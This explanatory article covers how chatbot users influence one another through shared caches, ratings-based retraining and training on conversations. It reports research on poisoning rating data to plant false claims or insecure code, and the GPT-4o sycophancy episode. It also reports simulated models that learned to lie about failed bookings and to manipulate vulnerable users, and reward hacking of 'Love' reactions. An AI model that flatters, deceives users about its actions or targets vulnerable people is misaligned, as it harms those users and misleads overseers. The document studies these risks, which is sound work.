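# How One User's Interactions Can Affect the AI Models Other Users Get

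## What users of one AI service share

An AI chatbot service such as ChatGPT or Claude runs the same model for many people at once. Their conversations are separate in most respects, but they all use the same *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Users also share the computers that hold the weights, the memory in those computers and, in some products, stores of notes and files. The *deployer* (whoever offers the model to users, whether the laboratory that trained it or a company building on it) may also keep what people type and how they rate the answers, and train a later version of the model on both.

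One person's use can affect another person through any of these shared parts, by influence or by disclosure. *Influence* means that one user's actions change what another user's model does, as would happen if strangers taught a chatbot to give bad advice. *Disclosure* means that one user's data, or a fact about it, becomes visible to another user, as would happen if a law firm's drafts turned up on a competitor's screen.

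### The path of one request

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot about the lease on her flat, then sends a second question. The model retains nothing from the first. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, a guide to the company's coding agent, explains that the software therefore sends the standing instructions, the project's notes and every earlier message along with each new one. This text is called the *context*, and it is the only information the model has for that request apart from its weights.

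Most of Ana's context is private to her, but she usually shares the standing instructions with other users, since a deployer tends to write one set for everyone who uses a product. Whether memory is private depends on the system. Claude's memory feature keeps a list of remembered topics, which the user can edit or delete. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026, it is on by default for individual plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise organisations. Other systems have *shared memory*, meaning notes or records that an AI agent writes during one user's session and may read during another's. This can put a stranger's words in Ana's context.

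The context then goes to a server, where it joins a *batch*, a group of requests, often from different users, that the hardware processes together. Early servers finished a whole batch before admitting new requests. *LLMRunner* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing such servers, credits a system called Orca with the method that replaced this, continuous batching. The scheduler now revises the batch each time the model produces another token (a word or piece of a word), so the requests processed alongside Ana's can change several times within one sentence. Ana shares the processor, the queue and the memory with the other users in the batch, but the model is designed to work out her answer only from her own tokens.

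Next the model reads the context. For each token, every layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to find which earlier tokens matter to them, and the values to draw information from those tokens. The server saves both lists so that it need not compute them again, and this store is the *KV cache*. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of how servers manage the store, give its size in bytes for one request as

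2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units within a layer), D the length of each list, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take separate space. A model built like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 80 layers, 8 heads and lists of length 128, at two bytes a number. That comes to 320 kibibytes per token. A context of 32,000 tokens needs about 10 gibibytes, and a hundred such requests at once need nearly a tebibyte, far more than a single graphics processor can hold.

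Operators share memory aggressively because of these sizes. Servers divide the KV cache into small blocks, often of 16 to 32 tokens, and assign them from a common pool as each request grows. When Ana's request ends and nothing else needs her blocks, they return to the pool, and the memory that held the state of her lease may soon hold the state of another user's homework. The server must track the blocks correctly to keep the two separate.

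*Prompt caching*, also called prefix caching, provides a further saving. The server keeps a KV cache after a request ends and reuses it when a new request begins with the same text. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that the server keeps the keys and values, not the tokens. The match must be exact from the first token onward. Requests in a conversation usually meet this condition because each turn repeats the turns before it. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling, examined a workload in which 80.6% of requests reused at least 90% of their prompt cache and only 8.3% reused less than 5%. Such high reuse does not necessarily mean that strangers are sending the same text, but one person's request can reuse another's cache when both requests begin with the same long instructions or the same document.

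How far one user's effect on others can reach depends on how the provider separates *tenants*, the customers, such as people or companies, whose data a shared service is meant to keep apart. Anthropic promises in *Prompt caching* that different organisations never share caches, even when their prompts are identical. OpenAI promises the same, and Microsoft does so for separate subscriptions to its Azure cloud. On its own platform, Anthropic also separates the workspaces within an organisation, but on Amazon's Bedrock service and the version of Claude that Google manages, the organisation is the only boundary. Two colleagues within the same boundary read the same cache when they send requests with the same opening text to the same model. In Claude Code this rarely happens by accident, because each conversation includes details of the user's machine and working directory, which make the openings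 differ.

Cached state does not last long. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes by default, restarting the period at each use, or for an hour at extra cost. Microsoft typically clears it after five to ten minutes of inactivity and always within an hour of the last use, though an extended option keeps it for up to 24 hours. These figures come from the providers themselves. Li and colleagues, however, observe that designs which move KV caches between machines, or keep them for reuse, generally do not specify isolation rules.

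After the model reads the context, it writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it uses the whole KV cache and adds an entry to it. The text is only for Ana, but it passes through software that handles many answers at once and has to return each to the right person.

Afterwards, the service may keep a log of the exchange and Ana's thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, if she gave one. These records stay private unless the deployer trains on them. What a deployer keeps depends on the product and the contract. Under Anthropic's zero-data-retention arrangement, which excludes certain models, the company doesn't store prompts or answers, but the KV cache and a fingerprint of the text remain in memory until the cache expires.

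### Why talking to a chatbot does not change it

In most AI services, the model does not learn from each conversation as it happens, though many people believe it does. Even if many users of these services repeated a falsehood, that would not change the model by the evening. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, points out that a leading model's weights stay fixed once it goes into service, and that telling the model it did a good job does not change them. Anthropic does not alter the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and it releases updated versions under new IDs.

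The belief is understandable because the model adapts within a conversation. Ana's corrections are in the context and shape the replies that follow. If the service has a memory feature, some of what she said will carry over to later conversations. Transformer describes this memory as a separate database that the model consults, much like an attached file. Chatbots also sometimes change overnight for reasons unrelated to Ana's conversation. The deployer may have rewritten the standing instructions, or the product name may now refer to a newer version of the model.

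Deployers have technical reasons to keep the weights fixed. A neural network trained on new material tends to lose what it knew before (catastrophic forgetting), and malicious users could easily corrupt a model that learned from every message. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, says that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests it passed beforehand may no longer apply. A customer who wants different behaviour can instead train a small set of extra weights that sits on top of the fixed ones, which changes only that customer's version. Google offers this option for its Gemini models.

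So Ana's thumbs-up can affect another user's model only slowly. The deployer has to keep the rating, train on it, and release the resulting *checkpoint*, a saved version of the weights. A few products speed this up by updating their models continuously from live use, and the popular belief is closer to the truth for them.

### Influence, disclosure and noninterference

Users can change the model that other people get without revealing anything about themselves to those people. For example, if ten thousand people give high ratings to short answers, the next release may give shorter answers to Ben, who has never rated anything and learns nothing about the people who did.

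Prompt caching can reveal one user's activity to another without changing the content of replies. If Ana and Ben share a cache, and Ben sends a request with the same long opening as one of hers, the server skips work it has already done and the reply starts sooner. Anthropic states that the response is identical to the one Ben would have received without caching. But Ben can tell from the speed that somebody recently sent that text. A test that compared only the wording of his answers would miss this effect.

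Computer security has a standard strict enough to rule out both. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it *noninterference*: nothing that one group of users does has any effect on what another group can see. They treated a computer system as a machine with a current state. Each user's command moves the machine to a new state, and each state determines what every user sees. Take any sequence of commands w, and write w − G for the same sequence with all the commands of group G deleted. In a lightly simplified notation, G does not interfere with a user u if

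view(w, u) = view(w − G, u) for every possible w.

In one of their examples, Ana can create, edit and delete a file on a computer she shares with Ben. If her commands do not interfere with Ben, nothing she does can change what he reads from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, he will always get the response that it does not exist, whatever she has done since. Noninterference fails even if Ben only tries to create a file with the same name and gets a message that the name is taken, without having read any of Ana's file.

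*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) presents the definition of noninterference as an experiment in which the system runs once with everyone's actions and again with one party's actions removed, to see whether the other party can tell the difference. For a chatbot, this would mean replaying a day of traffic without Ana's messages and comparing what Ben receives in each run. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so both runs would have to use the same random draws. A change in Ben's answers would show that Ana influenced them, while a change in their timing alone could disclose information about her activity.

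The result depends on what counts as visible to Ben. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their model captures all the information the system gives to users. An engineer who models the words of a reply but not its arrival time could prove that a service satisfies noninterference even though its cache leaks information. The definition still has an advantage over access rules. Rushby criticises such rules for describing a protective mechanism and offering no guidance where that mechanism is inadequate. For example, a service can enforce every file permission correctly and still fail the replay test.

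No ordinary chatbot service could pass that test in full. Ana's request uses processor time, which on a busy day can delay Ben's. Deployers who train on ratings do not want to pass it, since they collect ratings so that some users' judgements will improve the model for the rest. Rushby analyses a looser policy that suits them better, under which information may pass from one party to another only through a designated intermediary, such as an encryption device between a private machine and a public network. By analogy, a deployer could allow users to influence one another only through its own selection of training data. It could then limit how much any one person contributes, for instance with user-level differential privacy, which mathematically bounds how much all of one user's data can change the outcome of training.

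### The channels compared

The prompt cache retention times below are the providers' published figures. The other timings are typical values inferred from how each part works, and they vary by product.

| Channel | Shared part | Influence or disclosure | When the effect appears | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Weights, through training that favours well-rated answers | Influence | When a newly trained version enters service | Until later training reverses it or another version replaces the model |
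| Conversation text | Weights, through training on the text | Both | When a newly trained version enters service | As long as any version trained on the text remains in service |
| Continuous updates | Weights, revised while the service is running | Mainly influence | At the next update, possibly within hours | Until later updates overwrite it or the deployer restores an older checkpoint |
| Personalisation | A component fitted to many users' data | Mainly influence | When the deployer next refreshes the component | As long as the component reflects the other users' data |
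| Shared memory | Notes, records or files that an agent keeps | Both | In the next session that reads the entry | Until someone corrects or deletes the entry |
| Prompt caches | KV cache for a common opening text | Disclosure, through response time | At the next matching request, within seconds | Usually minutes to an hour; up to 24 hours with extended retention |
| Batches | The processor and its calculations | Mainly influence | Immediately | For that answer, and for the rest of any conversation that includes it |
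| Serving faults | Caches, queues or databases that fail to keep users apart | Mainly disclosure | Immediately | Until the operator repairs the fault; nobody can recall data already seen |

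## Retraining on users' ratings

A deployer that has kept Ana's ratings can use them to prepare a new checkpoint through *preference tuning*, which is training that makes the model more likely to give responses people rated well and less likely to give responses they rated badly. The deployer may also try out several candidate versions on a few users and release the one those users like best. In both cases, Ben gets the result with the next version.

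At first, deployers tuned chatbots mainly on the judgements of paid annotators, who compared replies using written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that these annotators may not share users' priorities. Users also notice faults that automated graders overlook. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise replies that users had complained about in real conversations. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it could read the complaint and in 70% when it could not. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

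The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision informed by the complaint had fixed the problem, and had a strong model compare the two revisions. It preferred the successful revision in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Human checkers agreed only weakly with the automated scoring of these real conversations, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But a similar bias appeared in the large model's revisions of replies that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, where they knew the right answer. A deployer that replaced its users with an AI judge would therefore lose some information, though written complaints carry far more of it than a thumbs-down does.

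### How reactions become a reward signal

Meta's chatbot lets users hold a finger on a reply and attach a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. Only about one message in a thousand receives one, but Han and colleagues chose to train on hearts because they were a better predictor than thumbs-up of whether a new user would still be active in the second week.

The researchers assembled a million replies and labelled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, so they selected examples to include 100,000 that had. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on this data to estimate how likely a reply is to receive a heart. This is called a reward model, and its estimate serves as a *reward signal*, a score that determines which responses the training favours.

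The reward model can score replies that no user has ever seen, which is how a small number of reactions can reshape a whole chatbot. Meta had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write four candidate replies to each prompt, then trained it towards the one with the best score. The score also included separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, built from annotators' judgements, and a penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. The team made three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

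Meta then gave the versions to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one, the latter an increase from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, and the version with the larger weight began to say goodbye when users weren't leaving. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% of the original's. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that the model learns to produce an easy feature that goes with high scores, whether or not it makes the reply better.

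So a user who had never pressed the heart would have received a more cheerful but somewhat less helpful assistant because other people had pressed it. Hearts can also affect a release even if the chatbot isn't trained on them. Across ten successive chatbot versions, the reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave it hearts. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

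### The KTO loss

A deployer can also train on ratings directly, without building a reward model first. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method for this, needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Users seldom supply such pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single replies marked good or bad.

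The loss is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, a study of how one user might abuse ratings, write it as

L(θ) = E [ 1 − σ( f β [ r(x, y) − z₀(x) ] ) ]

with

r(x, y) = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

z₀(x) = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

Here x is the conversation up to the reply, y is the reply, and f is the rating, +1 for thumbs-up and −1 for thumbs-down. The model being trained has weights θ and gives reply y to x with probability π_θ(y | x). A fixed reference model, normally the chatbot before this round of training, gives the same reply with probability π_ref(y | x).

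The term r, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call the implied reward, compares the two probabilities. It is positive if training has made the reply more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if the probability has not changed.

The term z₀ is the average of r over all the replies that the model in training might give to x. This average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It serves as the reference point from prospect theory, so a well-rated reply counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability by more than this average.

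The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it flattens out at both ends. The positive constant β sets how soon it flattens, and so how soon a single example stops changing the weights. E is the average over all the rated examples.

Suppose that β is 1 and z₀ is 0, and that training has doubled the probability of one reply. Then r is log 2, or about 0.69, and σ(r) is 2/3. If Ana gave the reply a thumbs-up, its loss has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, and training will keep raising its probability. If she gave it a thumbs-down, its loss has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, and training will lower its probability.

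The formula has no term for who gave the rating or whether the reply was true, so a thumbs-up makes a false reply more likely, just as it would a correct one.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and found that KTO matched or outperformed DPO, even though it learns from a weaker signal. KTO also handled imbalanced data, matching DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good replies. Both properties suit a commercial service, which gets plenty of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single replies but very few careful comparisons between replies.

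### Planting a claim with ratings alone

Researchers had already shown that corrupted preference data can corrupt a model. *Poisoning* means deliberately placing material in training data or memory so that the system later behaves wrongly. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of one preference dataset and 5% of another and measured the effect on 21 models. In one set of tests, they tried to make the models mention a chosen company or political topic whenever a user's message contained a certain phrase. Larger models were not reliably safer. The attack raised the rate of mentions by an average of 82 percentage points in one model with 14 billion parameters, 12 points in one with 13 billion and less than one point in one with 9 billion. Because the effect had a log-linear relationship to the share of poisoned data, Fu and colleagues concluded that even small amounts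 could change behaviour dramatically.

But their attacker could edit the training data, including the replies in it, which a chatbot's user can't do because the model writes the replies. Hillel and colleagues asked what a user could achieve with only prompts and ratings. They mainly targeted Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the planted claim was about an animal that does not exist. They simulated a user who gave a thumbs-up to replies containing the claim and a thumbs-down to correct ones. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 came from this user and the rest came from a public collection of rated replies, which represented other users' ratings.

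After training the model with KTO, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the animal, each with one true and one false option. The model had chosen the planted claim about 5% of the time before the attack. It chose the claim 51% of the time after one version of the attack and 65% after another. When the researchers put the poisoned examples directly into the training data, it chose the claim 97% of the time. They give the starting rate as 5% in one place and 0.05% in another, but the increase is large either way. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a deployer running only standard benchmarks would have seen nothing wrong.

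A model guessing between two options would pick the planted claim half the time, so the 51% result is more consistent with a model that no longer favors the right answer than with one that has adopted the wrong one. The 65% result is above chance, but at this scale of poisoning the model still generally gave its original answer when asked an open-ended question about the animal. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false claim in 16% of its answers. A poster for *LLM Hypnosis* reports open-ended success rates of 11% for the imaginary animal and 8% for a fake financial story, both after training on a large volume of data.

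The results for computer code were more worrying. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model chose code with a known security weakness in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it new information. If so, the more realistic danger is that malicious ratings will reinforce bad behaviour the model learned from its original training data but mostly avoids, rather than add invented facts.

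The workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO. The DPO effects were much smaller, at 11% in multiple choice (relative to the untrained model) and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call them comparable to the KTO results, which overstates them, but the DPO results do show that the weakness is not limited to one formula.

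A natural defence is to dilute bad ratings with good ones, and the researchers tested this with a false headline about the stock market. When they mixed 1,000 poisoned examples with 2,000 ordinary ones (a third poisoned), the rate at which the model chose the false headline rose from about 27% to 85%. When they mixed 1,000 with 10,000 (about 9% poisoned), it rose from about 32% to 73%. (In their discussion, they describe this second mix as 1 to 100, which does not match those numbers.) Cutting the poisoned share by nearly three-quarters reduced the rise only from 58 percentage points to 41.

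Hillel and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples. They suggest this is because every poisoned example pushes the weights in the same direction, while ordinary ratings, on topics such as recipes, essays and holiday plans, push in unrelated directions and do little to cancel that push.

The same 1,000 ratings might not have this effect on a commercial chatbot. The test used at most 10,000 ordinary examples, whereas a large service can collect millions of ratings, and two mixtures are too few to tell whether the effect levels off or keeps shrinking. Every poisoned example in the test reached the training set, but a real deployer could discard near-duplicates, ignore accounts that rate one odd subject hundreds of times, or sample so few ratings that most of the attacker's are left out. A deployer that trains through a reward model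 would also weigh ratings against other signals. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine.

Such filtering may not always be strong. Han and colleagues tried a light safety filter on Meta's reactions, saw only marginal improvement, and then kept adversarial examples in the data, relying on the separate safety reward to limit the damage. Their model of hearts was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. A polite but false reply about the stock market might get past both the safety reward and the model of hearts, though the helpfulness reward could still penalize it. Nobody has published a test of Hillel and colleagues' attack on such a pipeline, so the number of malicious ratings it would need there is unknown.

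### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of ratings changing a model for everyone involved no attacker. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case.

Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that ChatGPT told a user who had jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal that the plan had potential. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), adds that the model went beyond flattery by validating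 doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

According to that account, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals and updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and how much each signal counts affects the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory, fresher training data and other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

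OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before it released the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small number of ChatGPT users in a trial had liked it.

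Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how this decision was made, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful. In the trial, users preferred the replies of a candidate called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated people too extravagantly, but the company chose it because of the trial results.

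OpenAI thus relied on users' approval twice, first as a reward in training and then as a test of the finished model. It lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to please raters will tend to do well when raters test it, so the trial was poorly suited to catching this fault.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the standing instructions, which it could do quickly because they are only text in the context. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the weights, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was among the versions that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose the gains in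 mathematics, science and coding it had brought. It remained the default until August, when the less flattering GPT-5 replaced it.

The published accounts differ on how much ratings were to blame. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams identified a single cause, which was that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI at first gave a similar explanation, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but later attributed the problem to several changes. These explanations are compatible, because adding one reward signal reduces the relative influence of the others. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the new signal and compare the results, and neither of its accounts describes such an experiment.

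Even so, the episode is good evidence that users' ratings can affect other users on a very large scale. Ordinary users pressed a button when they liked a reply, and none of them could have foreseen or noticed their own contribution. Training on those ratings pushed the model toward the kind of replies they had approved, and hundreds of millions of other people then got a chatbot that praised bad ideas.

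OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give feedback, and treat personality or reliability problems as reasons to stop a launch even when trial results are good.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

After the April update, the model flattered everyone, which is why people noticed within hours. A model might instead behave well with most users and badly with the few who reward bad behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on ratings can produce such a model, at least in simulation.

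The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round they collected conversations, trained the model with KTO on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, and started again with the updated model. When all the simulated users were easy to exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot had to book tickets or tables with a tool that returned an error, which users could not see. Users tended to give the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

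The researchers then made most of the users rate responses sensibly. In a therapy-like setting, as few as 2% of users gave good ratings to a model that encouraged their harmful wishes. The model saw notes on each user's character, like those a memory feature might provide. After training, it gave the other 98% appropriate advice and encouraged the 2% to do whatever they wanted. In one comparison, two versions of the same chef confessed in identical words to shouting at their staff and snapping at their wives. When the notes described the chef as independent, the model offered to help him find the roots of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he needed to assert his dominance.

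The KTO formula shows how this can happen, because its variable x stands for everything in the context, including the notes. Training can therefore raise the probability of a reply after one set of notes and lower it after another, so good ratings from independent people do little to protect gullible ones. A person who rewards flattery makes the next version of the model more dangerous for strangers who resemble them.

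Common safeguards only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as it had before training. Tests that average over many prompts will miss behaviour that affects so few users.

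The users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers decided in advance that some would reward manipulation, and language models acted out their reactions. The notes also made the vulnerable users easy to spot, although in follow-up experiments, where half the users were exploitable, the model could identify them from subtler cues. Williams and colleagues argue that their results are relevant as long as a small fraction of real people reward manipulation in their ratings, which seems a modest assumption. The closest public evidence on whether a commercial model has ever learned to target such people is weak. OpenAI said of the April episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

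### Whether averaging makes ratings safe

Many people assume that a crowd of raters will cancel out its own mistakes. Ana may reward a wrong answer, but thousands of others will not, and her rating will vanish in the total. A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose that each rating of a reply is the sum of its true quality q, a bias b that all raters share, and a personal error e that differs from one rater to the next. Then

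average of n ratings = q + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

If the personal errors are independent, centre on zero and have a typical size s, the last term has a typical size of s/√n. With 10,000 ratings, that is s/100. The effect of slips of the finger, odd tastes and occasional malicious ratings shrinks in this way. The bias b stays the same however many ratings there are, so more data makes the deployer more confident in a figure that is still off by b.

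The GPT-4o episode suggests that b is real and favours flattery. Research at Anthropic points the same way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own or to actions against their values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations analysed. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

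These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and Sharma and colleagues allow that some users may simply want to defer to an AI. Either way, a deployer that trained on the ratings without correction would reward the conversations it has most reason to worry about. Adding a preference model would not necessarily fix this. The researchers tested one that was explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it too sometimes favoured the response with more potential for harm.

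The formula also relies on everyone rating the same thing. If Ana asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan, her complaint is good information about what she wants but misleading about what other users want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify real complaints by whether they should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. A deployer that pools the remaining complaints will train its chatbot to answer some users according to other users' preferences.

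Only the ratings that bear on a particular answer help protect it, so n may be small even if a service collects ten million ratings. There could be thousands of relevant ratings for a question about boiling eggs but only three for one about a minor medieval poet. Hillel and colleagues' imaginary animal is the extreme case, since no ordinary rater had any reason to mention it. Averaging therefore protects popular subjects much better than obscure ones, where errors are also less likely to be spotted after release.

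Users who rate messages are also unrepresentative of users as a whole. At Meta, users reacted to one message in a thousand, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Han and colleagues then increased the share of those reactions in the training data a hundredfold. The far larger group of users who didn't react had almost no influence on the training.

Averaging still helps on common questions, where it removes random error and makes one person's quirks hard to detect in the next checkpoint. A deployer can strengthen it by capping how much any one user contributes, which would also limit a determined attacker with a single account. A cap would have done little about the April update, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that most raters share, even if each of them rates only once.

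## Conversations used as training text

A thumbs-up on Ana's chat about her lease gives the deployer one bit of information. The deployer can also train on the chat itself, which may run to thousands of words. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out.

Training on text usually works the same way for a conversation as for a web page. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. For a text with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

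L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ( yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ )

where p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to each token. A thumbs-down can make a reply less likely, but this loss makes everything in the text more likely, including the landlord's name if Ana typed it. A deployer can leave Ana's messages out of the sum and count only the model's replies. That may not be enough. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examined models after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and found that they can memorise personal details that appear only in the input.

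Companies train models on users' conversations to improve the models that other users get. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) tells users that sharing their chats will help future Claude models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning for all users. An unwanted side effect is that a model may disclose the contents of one user's chats to others.

### Which conversations OpenAI and Anthropic use

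Both companies separate personal accounts from business ones. Their published rules at the end of 2026 are as follows.

| Service | Default | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Training allowed | Opting out, for new conversations |
| ChatGPT, Temporary Chat | No training | Saving the chat, which makes it an ordinary one |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | No training | The organisation opting in |
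| OpenAI's programming interface (API) | No training | The customer opting in |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those plans | Training allowed | Turning the setting off, or deleting the conversation |
| Claude for Work, Government and Education, and the Claude API | Outside the consumer training policy | A separate agreement with Anthropic |

The policy in the Claude row for personal accounts dates from 28 August 2025. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, and existing users had until 8 October to decide. Wheeler (2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic had previously trained only on the chats of users who turned the setting on, and it now trains on users' chats unless they turn it off.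 Wheeler adds that Anthropic may still process some content from people who opt out. The latest revision of the privacy policy, dated 8 July 2026 in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, keeps the choice.

Anthropic keeps the text for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. It also keeps feedback, such as a thumbs-up, for five years. One of Ana's conversations from late 2025 could therefore be used to train a model in 2030, unless she deletes it first.

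A company that promises not to train on conversations may still store them. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. It has not trained on API data by default since March 2023, but it tells developers that the logs it keeps to detect abuse may contain customers' prompts and the model's responses. Customers largely have to trust that a company is keeping its promise not to train on their data.

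These rules depend on the type of account, whatever the conversation contains. If a programmer works on an employer's private code through a personal Claude Max plan, the consumer rules apply, and Anthropic may train on the session unless the programmer has turned off the training setting.

### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A model has memorised a text if training has made that text unusually probable. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which makes longer passages harder to reproduce. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce 50 tokens about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.99 per token it will do so about 60% of the time.

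Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, because each copy pushes the weights the same way. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) also lists rare or unique sequences, larger models and longer prompts as factors that studies have linked to memorisation. Rarity can have the same effect as repetition because a model can't predict a rare sequence, such as a phone number, from general knowledge of the language, as it can the end of a common phrase. It can only reduce its loss on the number by storing it.

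Chat logs are especially prone to repetition because the software resends every earlier message with each new one. A deployer that saved each request separately would have twenty copies of the first message in a twenty-turn conversation. Removing duplicates solves this problem if it also catches copies with small differences, but it doesn't remove a secret that Ana mentions only once.

OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. A filter can recognise an email address by its form, but it will have more trouble with a description like "my landlord, the dentist opposite the station", which could identify a man in a small town just as well.

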